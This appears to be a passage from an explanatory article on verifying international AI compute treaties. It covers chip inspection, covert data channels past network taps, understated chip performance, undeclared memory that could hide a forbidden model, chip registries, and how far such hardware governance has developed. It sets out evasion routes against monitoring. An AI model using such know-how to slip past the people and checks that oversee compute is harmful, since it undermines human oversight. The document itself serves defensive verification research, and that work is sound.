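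This version of the problem is easier because the state only has to convince itself. It can design the chip, keep the layout secret and destroy as many samples as it likes without negotiating over who chooses them. If the chip is simple, it may be enough to make it with an older process, so that inspectors can photograph its features reliably. The state could also borrow an ally's chips, but then it would have to trust the ally. Even a state with its own foundry has to consider whether its rival has bribed an employee or tampered with the design software.

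The verifier also installs sensors around the servers to detect radio or sound signals that could carry data past the tap, and both states still have to check that this shared equipment works as specified. Cankaya aims to keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second, since eliminating them is much harder. A channel of 1,000 bits per second could carry about 5 million tokens a day at 16 bits each. That is too little to hide large-scale use of a data centre, but it could support a small covert project.

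The states also need to know how well the prover's AI chips perform. Baker and colleagues warn that an untrusted designer might understate a chip's performance. If 10,000 chips are each 20% faster than declared, the prover has the equivalent of 2,000 undeclared chips. The verifier can roughly estimate a new chip's performance by comparing it with a familiar chip. For a precise figure, Baker and colleagues suggest opening sample chips, which again means destroying them, to work out how many operations they perform per clock cycle, and measuring the clock speed separately.

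Undeclared memory causes a similar problem. To show that a chip holds no hidden model, the verifier can fill the chip's memory with random data and then ask for pieces of that data under a deadline. Cankaya estimates that a server can read its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds, so a late answer suggests the data was stored on another server. But if the chip has more memory than declared, the prover can keep a forbidden model in the undeclared part and still answer on time.

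Finally, the verifier has to know where the chips are. One commenter on the draft objected that the states would at least need a chip-tracking system they both trusted, because the taps can't monitor a secret data centre. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but left it out of the design, expecting the solutions to be more political than technical.

Harack and colleagues describe a registry that gives every AI chip a unique identifier. The identifier could be as simple as a patch of glitter glue, whose random pattern inspectors photograph. The photograph would show that a chip was the one registered, but not that it was free of trojans.

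### How much of this exists?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and found that those most needed for treaties were the least developed. One of these is an AI chip that measures its own computing. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features and another 4 years to deploy them widely enough. Cankaya's system is meant to avoid that wait by adding equipment to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

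Some of the parts already exist. Stock exchanges use network taps to record their traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. It runs on a programmable switch, but a treaty would probably require a version with fixed circuits, which nobody has built. Cankaya's emulator has reproduced the exact rounding of one small language model but is not yet optimised for speed. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun experiments on clearing memory and is studying whether splitters work at the speeds of the fastest data-centre links.

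Cankaya reports no prototype of the complete system. The draft leaves open how to install and power the verifier's devices securely, and how they could raise an alarm that the prover can't block. An attacker could also build a replica and practise the attack on it in secret. Cankaya answers that the attack would still have to defeat every layer of defence each time, and that one failure would expose it.

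That deterrent works only if the states can tell an attack from a malfunction. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and Cankaya leaves the states to decide how to investigate it. Even if one check in 100,000 failed by accident, a verifier making 10,000 checks a day would have to investigate a false alarm about every ten days.
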